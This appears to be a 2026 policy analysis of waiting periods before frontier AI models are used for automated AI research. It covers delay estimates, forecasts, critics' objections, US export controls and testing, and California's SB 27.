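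A simplified calculation shows where a figure like 126 days comes from. Suppose the speed of research depends only on the model that researchers may use. If that speed would normally grow by 10% during the wait, using the older model costs about 10% of each day's work. Adding up these losses gives, for short waits,

delay ≈ L × ln(R)

where L is the length of the wait and R is how many times faster research becomes over the whole period. A 14-day wait that causes a 37-day delay implies that research becomes about 14 times faster. With the same R, the formula gives 158 days for a 60-day wait. That is more than the simulated 126, because the approximation overstates the effect of long waits. If AI only doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would cost about 42 days.

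The simulation uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that advised against delaying public release alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts after METR found that Anthropic was working at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. All the group's forecasters now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

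Those dates depend heavily on assumptions about research taste, the judgement researchers use to choose experiments and interpret results. In the AI Futures model, AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant that separately models one part of research taste, the ability to judge whether a better test score reflects real value. This ability is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. In this variant, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029 if the ability improves by only 0.5 standard deviations a year, and in June 2027 if it improves at the faster rate.

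That assumption moves the date by 20 months, about five times as much as the simulated 60-day wait does. It may affect the length of the delay less than the date, because in the simplified formula the delay depends on how much research speeds up in total, not on when that happens. But if AI is a poor judge of research, the total speed-up could also be smaller, and a wait would then delay the date by less.

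*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates. These agree fairly well with Gould and Bostock's, as expected, since both sets come from the project's modelling.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
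| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A rule that covered only large jumps would probably achieve less. For the 14-day wait, Lifland assumes that the company keeps up the practice throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised to do.

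Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pre-training sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during those weeks, so the run will start later but with better methods. Amodei can still be right that six weeks is a lot to give up in a close race, because a company can lose its lead over a rival even if the delay does little to slow the technology.

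### The objections to Amodei's plan

Most published replies from people worried about AI risk argue that the plan is too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. If an AI that nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away, the waits would delay it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The simulated delay is less than half of that, because research continues during the waits.

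Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do too. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explains why Anthropic might disagree. If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with another company in the lead, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The argument is sound if those numbers are roughly right, but every company has a motive to believe that it is the safer one.

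Amodei also opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He considers it undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and people can build it safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

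Lifland disagrees with much of this. He thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. This plan accounts for the rivalry with China, but it depends on a deal that may never come. Leicht warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that a country could pause and then have to resume from a worse position.

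Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the assumption that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough. He considers Anthropic's highest safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in rivals copying them while everyone races. But he agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that AI companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with those rules. He also thinks America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

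According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. This criticism has some merit for mandatory audits and licensed testers, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It applies less to the waiting period, which mainly restricts companies that already use powerful models to automate their research.

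### What the US government did in 2026

The American government affected the timing of several releases in 2026, although no law set a waiting period. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Thirty days is also the maximum period of access, so a company could take part and give officials much less time.

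The restrictions that month looked less voluntary. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because a company that has seen a rival forced to withdraw its best products for 19 days will find an official request hard to refuse.

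In early November, officials were still refusing to release details of the government's AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without those details, developers can't plan their testing around the standard their models have to meet, and the public can't judge whether that standard is about safety at all.

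Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block releases, internal training and internal use. But he wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still thinks giving the government this power is better than relying on companies to judge their own models.

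California may go further. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in December. It would bar very large developers from using a frontier model to automate frontier AI research for a set period after the last change to the model's weights. During that period, they could still train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. The bill would take effect on 1 April 2027 and would also limit the share of computing power that a developer could spend on frontier research. Lifland and colleagues have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, so they are not neutral.

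| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government access up to 30 days before release | Voluntary, with details undisclosed |
| Export controls on AI models | Binding, and used against Anthropic in June |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's response to a government request |
| California's SB 27, a wait before research use | Bill, not yet law |
| Europe's 20 business days for outside testing | Code of practice that companies choose to sign |
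| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment |

### Fixed waits compared with evidence of safety

The main alternative to a fixed waiting period is to hold a model back until its developer has shown that it is safe enough. Amodei's plan includes both a waiting period and a rule that would block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

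The AI Futures Project thinks gates based on such evidence are the wrong tool for now and prefers limits on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. How well a gate works depends on the evidence and the people judging it. Apollo Research could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in the time it had, and a regulator with the same evidence would have had to guess. Anyone can check whether a company has observed a fixed waiting period, but the period is the same for harmless and dangerous models, and both can be released when it ends.

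A company can also let a fixed waiting period pass without testing the model. Amodei's proposal restricts research use for 60 to 90 days without requiring any tests in that time, though he would make testing mandatory under a separate rule. A wait without tests still serves the proposal's main purpose, which is to slow automated research, but it doesn't help find faults. A fourteen-day wait also contains only ten working days, half the number considered appropriate for most outside tests under Europe's code of practice.

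Developers might avoid either kind of rule by improving their models in small steps. If a rule covered only models at least 5 index points better than the previous one, a company that gained 2 points at a time would never have to wait. The proposal from annawang largely closes this loophole by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait. The first two steps would still be exempt, but the third would bring the total gain to 6 points and trigger the rule. Developers would face a penalty if they said a model was exempt and later found that it wasn't. SB 27 instead starts the waiting period at the last change to the weights, so each retrained version has to wait again.

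That strictness can be a problem in an emergency. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a version that could help stop it, waiting weeks to release that version would be absurd. Under annawang's exception, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for one specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or cancel the decision. SB 27's exception for safety and security is broader and needs no permission, so it is faster, but a company could claim that a lot of its ordinary research counts as security. The narrower exception seems better, provided the auditor can answer within hours.

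A wait that blocked public release would hurt smaller firms most. A large developer can keep selling its existing products for 60 days, while a start-up with one model may have nothing else to sell. SB 27 avoids most of this burden by allowing sales during the wait. It also covers only developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. This computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, California's existing law, so it would cover many models that SB 53 may miss.

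Exempting smaller developers leaves some capable ones free to move faster. A company could also fall behind rivals if it sells a model that it is not yet allowed to use for its own research, because a competitor outside the rule could buy access on the first day and use it to develop a successor. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research until the waiting period ends. This would help, but the refusals would have to withstand attempts by some very skilled and well-funded customers to get around them.

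Chinese developers are the largest group that an American rule would not cover. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, the simulated 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. On those figures, American companies could probably wait 60 days and stay ahead, but the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would require China to slow down as well.
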